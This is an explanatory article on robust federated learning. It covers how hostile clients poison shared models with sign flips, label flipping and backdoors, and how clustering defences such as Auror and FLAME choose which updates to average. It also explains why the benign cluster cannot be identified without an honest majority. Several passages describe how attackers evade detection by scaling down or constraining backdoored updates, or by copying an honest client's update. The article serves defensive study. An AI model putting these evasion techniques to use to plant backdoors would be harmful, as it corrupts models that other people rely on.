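# Choosing which cluster of client updates to aggregate in robust federated learning

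## Federated learning, poisoned updates and clustering

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes their passwords and private messages.

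Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether the client trained at all. An attacker who controls some of the clients can send back updates that damage the shared model. Robust federated learning is the study of how to get a good model despite such attacks. Many defences group similar updates into clusters and average only one cluster, so the server must choose which one to use.

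### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the model's weights w_t, picks a random set S_t of clients and sends each of them a copy. Client k holds n_k training examples. It makes one or more passes over them, adjusting the weights a little after each small batch, and returns its new weights. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1},\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t}n_k$$

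McMahan and colleagues call this Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Because all clients in a round start from the same w_t, each client can instead send the change it made, called its update, and the server can add the average update to w_t. In variants where the client takes a single step, the update is a gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the error. Both kinds of update are vectors with one entry per weight, and even the smallest network in the 2016 experiments had 199,210 weights.

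The factor n_k/n gives more weight to updates from clients with more data. This is sensible when clients are honest, but each client reports its own n_k. If 19 clients truthfully report 600 examples each and a malicious 20th client claims 11,400, its update gets half the total weight. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) therefore weights all clients equally, as did much earlier work on attacks and defences.

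Honest clients also send different updates, because their data differ. If the server could assign training examples to clients at random, each client's data would resemble the whole, and the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed). Real clients differ in habits, handwriting and vocabulary, so their data are non-IID. To test a severe case, McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had examples of only two digits. Averaging still worked, but slowly. With the same training settings, a network that reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on IID data needed 229 rounds on this split. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) distinguish a mild non-IID setting, where clients hold the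 classes in different proportions, from an extreme one, where each client holds a single class. In the extreme setting, two benign clients can send very different updates.

### What hostile clients send

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything. The crudest version flips the sign of an honest update, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from the other clients' updates. Nguyen and colleagues ran a subtler version against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.16% to 46.72%.

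Label flipping is a narrower attack, in which the attacker relabels training examples of one class as another, such as spam as non-spam, and then trains exactly as the protocol prescribes. Jebreel and colleagues stress that this takes little skill and is hard to notice, because the model still handles the other classes much as before.

A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of a photograph, while it answers normally on ordinary inputs. The categories overlap. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, count relabelling pictures of 30 km/h signs as 80 km/h among the ways of planting a backdoor. Clean accuracy (the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs) is a poor measure of either sort of targeted attack. A better measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that the model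 classifies as the attacker wants.

Suppose a round has 20 clients, 12 benign and 8 hostile, and the server does not know these numbers. In one entry of the update vector, every benign client sends +1 and every hostile client sends −1. The plain average is (12 − 8)/20 = 0.2, so the entry moves in the right direction at a fifth of the speed it would with only benign clients. If the hostile clients double the length of their updates, the average becomes (12 − 16)/20 = −0.2, and the entry moves in the wrong direction even though the attacker controls a minority of clients.

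The number of poisoned updates can also change from one round to the next. The server samples new clients each round, and *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers hostile clients that decide each round whether to send poisoned or honest updates. A defence tuned to eight poisoned updates may receive none in one round and fifteen in another.

### Measuring the difference between two updates

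To group updates the server needs a measure of how far apart two of them are. Most of the defences use one of these, or both:

$$d_{\text{Euclid}}(u,v)=\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

$$d_{\cos}(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two updates. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at a right angle and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues group updates by cosine distance because an attacker can't change it by multiplying an update by ten. But it also can't separate updates that differ only in length. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) are at cosine distance 0, so they are grouped together and the longer one dominates their average.

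The Euclidean distance between those two updates is 9. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length, but direction has little effect when the updates are short. For example, (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) point in opposite directions but are only 0.2 apart, while the harmless updates (1, 0) and (1.3, 0) differ only in length and are 0.3 apart.

An attacker can evade measures of both angle and length at once. Nguyen and colleagues describe some backdoored models that stand out by their angle, others that stand out by their length, and a third kind that neither measure separates from the benign models, because the attacker has trained it under constraints or scaled it down. Disguising a model this way also weakens its effect on the shared model.

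Label flipping shows most clearly in the weights that feed two output neurons, one for the original class and one for the false class. Jebreel and colleagues point out that this change stands out less in the whole update vector as the model gets larger, whichever distance the server uses. Some defences therefore compare only part of each update, or first reduce all the updates to a few dimensions. Zhang and colleagues reduce them to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the updates vary most.

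### Three ways to form clusters

McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish partitioning, which puts every point into some group, from clustering in their stricter sense, which looks for natural groups and may leave points out.

k-means is a partitioning method. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, a guide to the methods in a widely used Python library, breaks it into three steps: choose k starting centres, assign each point to the nearest centre, move each centre to the mean of its points. The last two steps repeat until the centres stop moving. The aim is to make the sum of squared Euclidean distances from points to their centres as small as possible. The method favours compact, round groups, and a different choice of starting centres can give a different answer.

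The user has to choose k, and defences commonly set it to two, with one cluster for benign updates and one for poisoned updates. With k = 2 the server always gets two clusters, even in a round where nobody attacks. Two clusters can also be too few when several attacks happen at once. If four of the eight hostile clients plant one backdoor and the other four plant an unrelated one, the updates form three natural groups, of 12, 4 and 4, so at least one cluster must mix two groups. If four poisoned updates are grouped with the benign ones, they make up a quarter of that cluster.

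DBSCAN needs no preset number of clusters. *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise* (Ester, Kriegel and colleagues, 1996) defines it with two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, as do other points within the radius of a core point. All remaining points are noise, which descriptions of the defences call outliers. The method accepts any distance function, including cosine distance.

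DBSCAN can put two distant updates in the same cluster if a dense chain of other updates connects them. In principle, an attacker could create such a chain. The more immediate problem is that DBSCAN uses the same radius everywhere. If the radius is too large, neighbouring groups merge, and if it is too small, honest updates become outliers. No single radius suits a whole training run, because the updates change. On the three datasets that Nguyen and colleagues plotted, benign updates grew shorter as training went on, so a Euclidean radius that separates benign from malicious updates in an early round may put both in one cluster in a late round. Zhang and colleagues reject a fixed radius for this reason.

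HDBSCAN doesn't require a chosen radius because it considers all radii. Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed it, and the documentation of hdbscan, a Python implementation, describes its steps. The algorithm first moves isolated points further away by redefining the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and each point's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour (this k is unrelated to the k of k-means). It then links all the points and lowers a distance threshold, cutting every link longer than the threshold, so that one large group breaks into smaller and smaller ones.

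The main setting, the minimum cluster size, governs how the algorithm reads each break. If both parts reach the minimum size, the break is a true split into two clusters. If one part is too small, its points have merely "fallen out", and the larger part carries on as the same cluster. To choose among the clusters in the resulting tree, HDBSCAN scores each by its stability,

$$\sum_{p\in C}(\lambda_p-\lambda_{\text{birth}}),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\text{distance}}$$

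where λ_birth marks the threshold at which cluster C appeared and λ_p the threshold at which point p left it. Large clusters that survive over a wide range of thresholds score highest. The algorithm keeps the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total, and any point outside them is an outlier. Multiplying all the distances by ten changes nothing in the result, a property that scikit-learn lists as an immediate advantage over DBSCAN.

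The minimum cluster size can determine whether the server has to choose between clusters. Suppose the 20 updates first split into the 12 benign and the 8 poisoned. With a minimum of 5, the default in hdbscan's *API Reference*, the server gets two clusters and has to choose one. With a minimum of 11, just over half, the 8 poisoned updates count as points that fell out of the original cluster, which continues with the 12 benign ones. There can't be a second cluster, because two groups of 11 would require 22 updates. By default, however, the library does not return a single cluster that began as the whole dataset. Since that is the only cluster available here, all 20 updates come back as outliers unless the user changes the default.

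### From clusters to a new model

In a clustering defence, the server first groups the updates, using one of the methods above and a chosen distance. It then applies a selection rule, such as "take the largest", to choose a group. Finally, it aggregates the selected updates, either with a plain average or more cautiously, for instance by shortening the long ones first. Because the clusters have no labels, a server with a bad selection rule may separate the 12 from the 8 perfectly and still average the 8.

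Selecting the hostile cluster is the worst of the four errors the server can make. Every update in the average is then poisoned, because the defence has removed the benign updates that would have diluted the attack. With the numbers used earlier, the entry that should move by +1 moves by −1, whereas with no defence it would have moved by +0.2.

Even if the server selects the benign cluster, that cluster may contain poisoned updates. The contamination φ is the fraction of updates in the selected cluster that are poisoned. If three of the eight hostile clients imitate the benign ones well enough to join their cluster, the server averages 15 updates and φ = 3/15 = 0.2. Without a defence, the poisoned fraction would be 0.4. Whether 0.2 is low enough depends on the attack. An untargeted attack at this level may only slow training, while a backdoor may still succeed.

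Discarding benign updates is also an error, but it is harder to notice. Non-IID data may divide the 12 benign clients into a group of seven and a group of five, and a server that keeps only the seven has φ = 0 and a worse model. If the other five were the only clients with pictures of some digit, the model never learns that digit. Benign updates can be lost even when no client attacks. If the eight hostile clients send harmless updates for a round, k-means with two clusters still divides the 20 updates, perhaps 11 to 9, and a rule that keeps the larger cluster discards nine of them. Nguyen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both criticise defences that force a two-way split for this reason.

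Lastly, the server may find no usable cluster. This cannot happen with k-means, which always returns the number of clusters the user asked for, but it can happen with the density methods. A DBSCAN radius that is too small turns all 20 updates into outliers, and strongly non-IID data may leave no dense group of 11 for HDBSCAN to find. The server must then either skip the round, losing the work of 12 honest clients, or average all the updates and accept a contamination of 0.4.

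## Why the clusters do not show which one is benign

Even if clustering separates the updates perfectly, it gives the server only the number of groups, their sizes and the distances between them, none of which identifies the benign group.

### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose 20 clients send updates, and the server finds two well-separated groups: group A, with ten updates near +1, and group B, with ten near −1. In world 1 the clients behind A are benign and those behind B are hostile. In world 2 it is the other way round. The argument that no selection rule is safe here has three premises:

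1. The server has only the updates. It holds no data of its own and knows nothing about individual clients.
2. Both worlds are possible. Honest training could have produced either group, and hostile clients can send whatever they like.
3. The selection rule gives the same answer whenever the updates are the same.

The 20 updates are identical in the two worlds, so the server selects the same group in both. If it selects A, it averages ten poisoned updates in world 2, and if it selects B, it averages ten poisoned updates in world 1.

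Dropping the third premise and letting the server choose at random helps little. If the server selects A with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2, and one of these is at least one half. Averaging all 20 updates instead of choosing a cluster also fails, because the average is about 0, which is wrong in both worlds.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove a general version that covers such compromises. They consider methods whose output must always lie within some distance r of the honest answer. With one honest and one hostile participant, the hostile one can behave like an honest participant whose best answer lies slightly more than 2r away. The method cannot tell which one is honest, so its output would have to be within r of both answers, which is impossible. They conclude that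 no deterministic method can give this guarantee, for any r, when half or more of the participants are hostile.

The second premise is the most open to challenge. If the server knew that honest training could never produce updates like those in B, it could rule out world 2. But this is hard to know when client data are non-IID. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that a server can mistake an honest client with unusual data for a hostile one.

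### What an honest majority adds

Most defences choose between the clusters by assuming an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the updates in a round are benign. If the clusters have 12 and 8 updates, the larger one cannot be hostile under this assumption, so the server can select it.

When clusters A and B have ten clients each, assuming that more than half of the clients are benign does not show which cluster is benign. This assumption rules out both the world where only A is benign and the world where only B is, because neither has 11 benign clients. The clustering must then have made a mistake. Perhaps all of A and one member of B are benign, or perhaps all of B and one member of A, and the server again cannot tell which. If the server assumes only that at least half of the updates are benign, both original worlds remain possible.

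Even with groups of 12 and 8, the server also has to assume that each group is entirely benign or entirely poisoned. An honest majority among the 20 clients still allows up to nine hostile ones, and all nine could be in the group of 12, leaving it with only three benign updates.

### Not knowing how many clients are hostile

A defence that works with an "unknown number" of hostile clients may still require them to be fewer than half of all clients. If one cluster contains only benign clients and the other only hostile ones, the server can then select the larger cluster, whether the split is 11 to 9 or 19 to 1. Some aggregation methods also work without the exact number of hostile clients. Taking the median of each entry does, but a trimmed mean needs a value for f, because it discards the f largest and f smallest values of each entry and averages the rest.

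Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to make many methods work without knowing what fraction of the data is corrupt. They start with an estimator that takes a guess β at that fraction. If β is at least the true fraction α, the estimate x_β lies within a known distance g(β) of the true value, and g grows with β. If β is too small, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. A cautious user would therefore choose a large β and accept a loose guarantee.

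Jain and colleagues instead run the estimator on a series of guesses. They keep the smallest guess β̂ whose estimate is compatible with the estimate from every larger guess β, in the sense that

$$d(x_\beta,x_{\hat\beta})\le g(\beta)+g(\hat\beta)$$

Every guess from α upwards gives an estimate near the truth, so these estimates are all compatible with one another, and β̂ can't be larger than α. The chosen estimate is also compatible with x_α, so its distance from the truth is at most g(β̂) + 2g(α), and so at most 3g(α). Not knowing α therefore triples the error bound, with a small further increase from the gaps between guesses. A variant that is harder to compute reduces the factor to two, which is provably the best possible.

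The result holds only if the true corrupt fraction does not exceed the estimator's breakdown point, the largest corrupt fraction at which it still gives a meaningful answer. That point is always below one half, so the method helps with an unknown minority but not with two groups of ten. The proof covers estimating a distribution or its parameters, and Jain and colleagues leave gradient descent as an open problem. The user must also know g, which often depends on how much the honest data vary.

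That last condition is a problem in federated learning, where the server rarely knows how much benign updates should differ. Jain and colleagues give a counterexample that can be adapted to 20 updates. Suppose that in one entry 18 updates equal 0 and two equal 21. In one possible case, two clients are hostile and the benign ones agree perfectly, so the right answer is 0. In the other, nobody is hostile and two clients have unusual data, so the right answer is the plain average, 2.1. The ideal guarantee scales with both the spread of the honest data and the corrupt fraction, so it allows essentially no error in either case, because the first has no spread and the second has no corruption. No estimate is close to both 0 and 2.1, even though at least 18 of the 20 clients are honest.

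Later work supports the result with similar reservations. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) restates that it holds in many cases. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption level at 0.20 and varied the assumed level from 0.01 to 0.46. Most estimators' error hardly changed, though one did worse when the assumed level was too low.

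If any number of clients may be hostile, the two-worlds argument applies to every split, including 19 to 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *MUDGUARD* that a cluster's size doesn't show whether it is malicious when hostile clients may be the majority. They raise this objection to FLAME, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, which treats the smaller cluster as malicious.

Changes in the number of hostile clients from round to round also matter. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), most algorithms let the set of hostile participants change during a run but assume that their number never exceeds a fixed f. Random sampling makes that limit hard to ensure. If 40% of a large client population is hostile and the server samples 20 clients, the probability that at least ten are hostile, leaving no honest majority, is 0.24. The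 probability of losing the honest majority falls to about 0.003 if 20% of the population is hostile, and to about 0.03 if 40% is hostile but the server samples 100 clients. A server that relies on an honest majority therefore needs a population that is well over half honest, large samples, or both.

### The error that remains with an honest majority

Now suppose that the majority is honest in every round and the server knows the exact number f of hostile clients. It still can't always recover the average of the benign updates. Allouah and colleagues measure the remaining error with a robustness coefficient, κ. Let F be the server's whole procedure for turning n updates into one, including any clustering and selection. F has coefficient κ if, for all possible updates x_1, …, x_n and every set S of n − f of them,

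$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2\le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

where x̄_S is the mean of the updates in S. The left side is the squared error if S is the benign set, and the right side is κ times the variance of the benign updates. Because the server doesn't know which set is benign, the inequality must hold for all of them. A smaller κ is better. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpen the definition by taking the smallest κ that works, so that each procedure has a single value.

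No procedure can have a coefficient below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{f}{n}$$

where ε is the hostile fraction. Allouah and colleagues prove this with another pair of worlds. For 20 clients, 8 of them hostile, let 12 updates equal 0 and 8 equal 1. If the 12 are the benign ones, their variance is zero, and F must return exactly 0. But perhaps the 8 updates at 1 are benign along with 4 of those at 0, and the 8 hostile clients have copied those 4. The benign mean is then 8/12, or 2/3, and the benign variance is 2/9. F still returns 0, so its squared error is 4/9, twice the variance. Hence κ is at least 2.

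Both worlds have 12 benign clients, so assuming an honest majority rules out neither. In the world with the copies, 8 of the 12 clients in the larger cluster are hostile, while the smaller cluster is entirely benign. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) test an attack of this type on non-IID data in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*. All the hostile clients copy the update of one honest client, chosen because its update lies far out along the direction in which honest updates vary most.

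Xu and colleagues also restate the lower bound and compare it with the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for three standard methods. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Krum returns the update closest to its n − f nearest neighbours. The table gives their values for ε up to 0.4, and its last row applies the same formulas to ε = 0.45.

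| Hostile fraction ε | Lower bound for any procedure | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 7.11 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 7.88 | 12.25 | 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 148.5 | 121 | 33 |

The square roots of these bounds give the error as a distance. At ε = 0.2, the unavoidable worst-case error is 0.58 times the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a benign update and the benign mean. At 0.4 it is 1.41 times that distance, and at 0.49, where the bound is 24.5, it is about five times. At 0.5 there is no finite bound, which agrees with the two-worlds argument.

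The figures for the three methods are upper bounds, so the true coefficients may be lower. Bareilles and colleagues show that some earlier analyses were looser than people had thought, although they lower the bound for Krum only slightly, from 18 to about 17.5 at ε = 0.4. They also give the first guarantee for MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates that lie closest to their neighbours and so comes nearer to selecting a cluster. When MultiKrum averages n − f updates, their bound is about 4.4 at ε = 0.2 and 17.3 at ε = 0.4.

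Since κ multiplies the variance of the benign updates, the same hostile fraction can do more harm when data are non-IID. Longer training doesn't remove the problem, because only one term in Allouah and colleagues' convergence guarantee shrinks with the number of rounds. The other term, 4κG², stays the same. Here G² is an upper bound on how much the benign clients' gradients differ.

### Information that can settle the choice

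The server needs information besides the updates to tell which clusters are benign. One option is a limit on the number of hostile clients. The usual limit is an honest majority, but a tighter one can let the server keep smaller groups. If at most 4 of 20 clients are hostile, a group of five must contain at least one benign update. If each group is also entirely benign or entirely hostile, the server can keep that group along with the larger ones.

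The server can also make an assumption about the shape of the hostile group, for example that clients with a common goal send unusually similar updates and so form the denser cluster. This could break a tie between two groups of ten, but it is risky because the attacker decides what the poisoned updates look like.

A reference that the server trusts independently of the updates can work even when most clients are hostile. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study the case where most of the data may be corrupt but a few points are verified to come from the true source. When there are no such points, they consider returning several candidate answers. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes how to combine these ideas by reducing the untrusted data to a short list of candidates and then using the trusted points to choose among them.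 The number of trusted points can be far smaller than the dimension of the data, which matters when an update has hundreds of thousands of entries. The accuracy of the final answer is still limited by the accuracy of the candidates on the list.

In federated learning, the reference might be a known benign client or a small clean dataset on the server. The defences FLTrust and Zeno++ use such a dataset. Wang and colleagues object that it must follow the same distribution as the clients' data, which federated learning is supposed to keep private.

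## Choosing the largest cluster

If more than half of the updates in a round are benign, and one cluster contains all the benign updates and no poisoned ones, that cluster is larger than all the others combined. The server can then choose correctly by aggregating the largest cluster, without having its own data or knowing how many clients are hostile.

Auror, a defence from 2016, and FLAME, from 2021, both rely on these three conditions, but they form their clusters in different ways.

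### Auror: two groups for each weight

*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) studies a setting similar to federated learning, in which each user computes a gradient on private data, adds random noise to protect privacy, and sends the result to a server. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the users are hostile.

Auror does not cluster whole updates. It looks at one entry of the gradient at a time:

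1. For each entry, it runs k-means with k = 2 on the values that the users sent. It uses only the first ten passes of training, when hostile and benign values differ enough.
2. It measures the distance between the two cluster centres. If the distance exceeds a threshold α, the entry counts as "indicative". Auror ignores all other entries.
3. For each indicative entry, it marks the users in the smaller cluster as suspicious.
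4. It discards every user who is suspicious in more than half of the indicative entries, and the server trains the model on the rest.

Shen and colleagues tested their defence, Auror, with 30 users, 10% to 30% of them hostile. On the MNIST digits, each hostile user filled its dataset with images of one digit labelled as another. With 30% hostile users and no defence, the attack success rate averaged 96% across all pairs of digits. Auror identified every hostile user and brought the rate below 5%. The resulting model was at most 3 percentage points less accurate than one trained without an attack.

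The vote in step 4 protects users who land in the smaller cluster by chance. When the attack relabelled sevens as eights, Auror found 64 indicative entries, all in the network's last layer. Two benign users fell into the smaller cluster for three of those entries, far short of the 32 that would have put them at risk.

An attacker can escape detection by poisoning less data. When a fifth of the users were malicious and each poisoned only 14% of their data, Auror detected none of them, and the attack succeeded on 34% of its target images. Shen and colleagues count this as a defeat for the attacker, but that would be hard to accept in spam filtering, where the same success rate would let through about a third of the attacker's messages.

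### The cost of a forced split

Nguyen and colleagues list Auror among the defences that force a two-way split and so lose benign updates when there is no attack. Their description omits Auror's threshold α. Without an attack, the two cluster centres may differ by less than α in every entry, in which case Auror discards no clients.

How well this works depends on the value of α. Suppose all the updates are benign and the values of one entry are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. k-means splits the values near their mean, and with many clients the two centres end up about 1.6σ apart. So α has to be larger than 1.6σ, or Auror will flag ordinary variation as an attack, but smaller than the distance a real attack creates between the centres. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for a set of German traffic signs. They write that the right value depends on the distribution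 of the training data, which a federated server cannot access.

Non-IID data weaken both safeguards. The benign values spread out more, so more entries pass the threshold, and the vote no longer averages out the differences between benign clients because those differences are not just chance. If five of 20 benign clients are the only ones with pictures of some digit, their updates differ from the other 15 in the same last-layer weights every time. They may land in the smaller cluster for most of the indicative entries, in which case Auror discards all five.

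In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a similar objection. They expected Auror to reduce the model's accuracy by discarding many of the most "interesting" participants, and noted that Shen and colleagues had not tested this. The abstract of *AUROR* claims that accuracy stays nearly unchanged when nobody attacks, but every reported test of the defence includes at least one hostile user.

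*FL-CLEANER* (2025) returns one cluster or two, depending on whether it finds signs of an attack, and reportedly excludes under 1% of benign clients in the worst case. It starts from the client that looks least anomalous and adds others to it, so it does not depend on which group is larger. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) still forces a split into two clusters and excludes one, but it chooses by distance from the global model instead of by size.

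### FLAME: one cluster or none

FLAME builds the majority rule into the clustering itself. For n clients, its selection step works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of clients, which makes 190 distances for 20 clients.
2. Run HDBSCAN on these distances with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1.
3. Keep the clients in the resulting cluster and discard all the others as outliers.

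FLAME then shortens the long updates and adds random noise to the average, as a second line of defence.

With 20 clients the minimum cluster size is 11, so HDBSCAN can find at most one cluster. Its tree can still contain several candidates for that cluster. Any two groups of at least 11 out of 20 updates share a member, so the candidates are nested, from all 20 updates down to the smallest group in the tree with at least 11. HDBSCAN picks the most stable candidate.

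This design removes the need to identify a hostile group. Eight poisoned updates are too few to form a cluster, whether they lie close together, split into two groups of four or scatter. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting so that FLAME could handle several unrelated backdoors in the same round.

The drawback is a narrow margin for benign updates that lie far from the rest. If f of the n clients are hostile and n is even, the number of benign updates that can stray while the others still reach the minimum size is

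$$(n-f)-\left(\frac n2+1\right)=\frac n2-f-1$$

If 8 of 20 clients are hostile, only one of the 12 benign updates can stray from the rest. If two stray, the remaining ten are too few to form a cluster on their own, so any cluster that HDBSCAN returns must include a poisoned update or one of the strays. Six benign updates can stray if only three clients are hostile, but none can if nine are.

It is also ambiguous whether to compare the clients' updates or their complete models, each of which is the global model plus an update. Scaling up an update doesn't change its cosine distance to the other updates, but it can change the complete model's distance to the other models, and the pseudocode from Nguyen and colleagues compares complete models. If the global model is (10, 0), the update (0, 1) gives the model (10, 1), at a cosine distance of 0.005 from the global model. An update ten times as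 long gives (10, 10), at a distance of 0.29. Comparing complete models therefore exposes updates that an attacker has scaled up, but makes scaled-down ones harder to detect.

Both defences require the server to inspect each client's update, which can reveal information about the client's data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered Auror unusable in federated learning for this reason. Nguyen and colleagues offer a version of FLAME in which two servers that do not collude each hold half of the information and compute the clusters jointly. This version replaces HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, which needs less computation, and searches for a suitable radius. With 100 clients and their largest model, a word predictor with about 20 million weights, one round took about six hours of server time.

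*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes two other defences that use similar clustering on different features. FreqFed treats each update as a signal, keeps only the low-frequency coefficients, which capture its broad pattern, and runs HDBSCAN on the cosine distances between updates' coefficients. SignGuard filters updates by how their entries divide between positive and negative, and aggregates only updates from clients that appear in both of two selected sets. Better features may separate the groups more cleanly, but they do not help a server that chooses the largest cluster in a round where most updates are poisoned.

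### What the two defences discard

Nguyen and colleagues ran their own implementation of Auror and FLAME against a backdoor attack in which hostile clients train under a constraint that keeps their models close to the benign ones. They report the share of discarded updates that were poisoned and the share of kept updates that were benign. They call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate, though those terms usually mean something else. The last column of the table gives whole numbers that reproduce their percentages, assuming 100 clients per round.

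| Data | Defence | Poisoned share of discarded updates | Benign share of kept updates | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Auror | 0% | 90.0% | None discarded, 10 poisoned kept |
| Reddit comments | FLAME | 22.2% | 100% | 45 discarded, 35 of them benign |
| Traffic of household devices | Auror | 0% | 70.2% | 16 discarded, all benign, 25 poisoned kept |
| Traffic of household devices | FLAME | 59.5% | 100% | 42 discarded, 17 of them benign |

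On the device data, Auror removed 16 benign updates and no poisoned ones, which raised the contamination from 0.25 to about 0.30. The backdoor then worked on every attacked input, as it did on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 26.1% with Auror and 89.8% with no defence. These results come from a paper that proposes a rival defence, and the attack is much stealthier than the one Shen and colleagues built Auror to stop. They still show that Auror can remove benign updates and keep poisoned ones when the poisoned updates don't form the smaller group.

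FLAME kept only benign updates in both of these tests, but it also discarded many benign ones. On the Reddit data it seems to have kept 55 of the 90 benign updates, only slightly more than the minimum of 51. A rule that requires only a bare majority can therefore discard nearly half of all updates even when few clients are hostile.

When nobody attacks, this loss can do little harm. Nguyen and colleagues trained models for six types of household device with benign clients only. FLAME needed an average of 1.67 more rounds than undefended training, and at most four more, to reach 99% of the undefended accuracy. The clients in that test held slices of traffic from the same type of device, so losing some of them did little harm, unlike losing the only clients with some kind of data.

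Nguyen and colleagues tested how varied data affect FLAME by dividing the CIFAR-10 clients into ten groups and giving each group a growing share of images from a single class. When the share was large, the clustering no longer identified the poisoned updates. The noise still blocked the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. They measured this late in training, when the global model had nearly converged and one round of poor selection could do little damage.

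The third condition, that poisoned updates stay apart, failed most clearly in a test with 200 clients, 80 of them hostile. Each hostile client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the poisoned models filled the gap between the benign group and the most extreme attackers. FLAME's clustering then discarded only benign updates, which raised the poisoned share from 40% to 67%. These figures are consistent with a cluster of about 120 updates that includes all 80 poisoned ones. Without the clipping and noise, the backdoor succeeded every time.

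The largest cluster can be mostly hostile even when most clients are honest. If 8 of 20 clients are hostile and the server keeps a cluster of 11, all 8 could be in that cluster, giving a contamination of 8/11, or 0.73.

### Sampling can remove the honest majority

Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of hostile clients from 25% to 60% and found, as they expected, that FLAME worked only below 50%. At 50% it accepted every update, and above 50% it selected mostly poisoned ones.

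The share that matters is the one among the clients that take part in the round. If the server draws m clients at random from a population of N, of whom f are hostile, the probability that exactly i of the m are hostile is

$$P(i)=\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

The number of hostile clients sampled in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution. If 45 of 100 clients are hostile and each round samples 10, hostile clients are a majority in 25.1% of rounds and tie with honest clients in another 24.6%. About half of the rounds therefore lack an honest majority, even though most of the 100 clients are honest.

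If six of the ten clients in a round are hostile and clustering separates their updates perfectly from the honest ones, a server that selects the larger cluster averages only poisoned updates. If five are hostile, neither group reaches FLAME's minimum cluster size of six.

The next table gives the probability that a round has no honest majority, counting ties, for a population of 100.

| Hostile clients out of 100 | 10 sampled | 20 sampled | 50 sampled |
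|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 30 | 13.8% | 3.1% | 0.001% |
| 40 | 36.1% | 22.1% | 3.3% |
| 45 | 49.6% | 39.9% | 21.1% |

Larger samples help a lot when the hostile share is well below half, but the benefit grows slowly with sample size when the share is near half. With 45 hostile clients, a server that samples half of the population still lacks an honest majority in a fifth of the rounds.

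Small probabilities also add up over a training run. With 20 hostile clients and 20 sampled per round, each round has only a 0.06% chance of being bad, but the chance of at least one bad round in 500 is about 28%. With 10 sampled per round, about 13 of the 500 rounds would be bad on average.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the sample must be to avoid this. Let β be the hostile share of the population, T the number of rounds and p the desired probability that every round has an honest majority. A sample of the following size is enough:

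$$m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}}{D}\right\rceil+2,\qquad D=-\tfrac12\ln\bigl(4\beta(1-\beta)\bigr)$$

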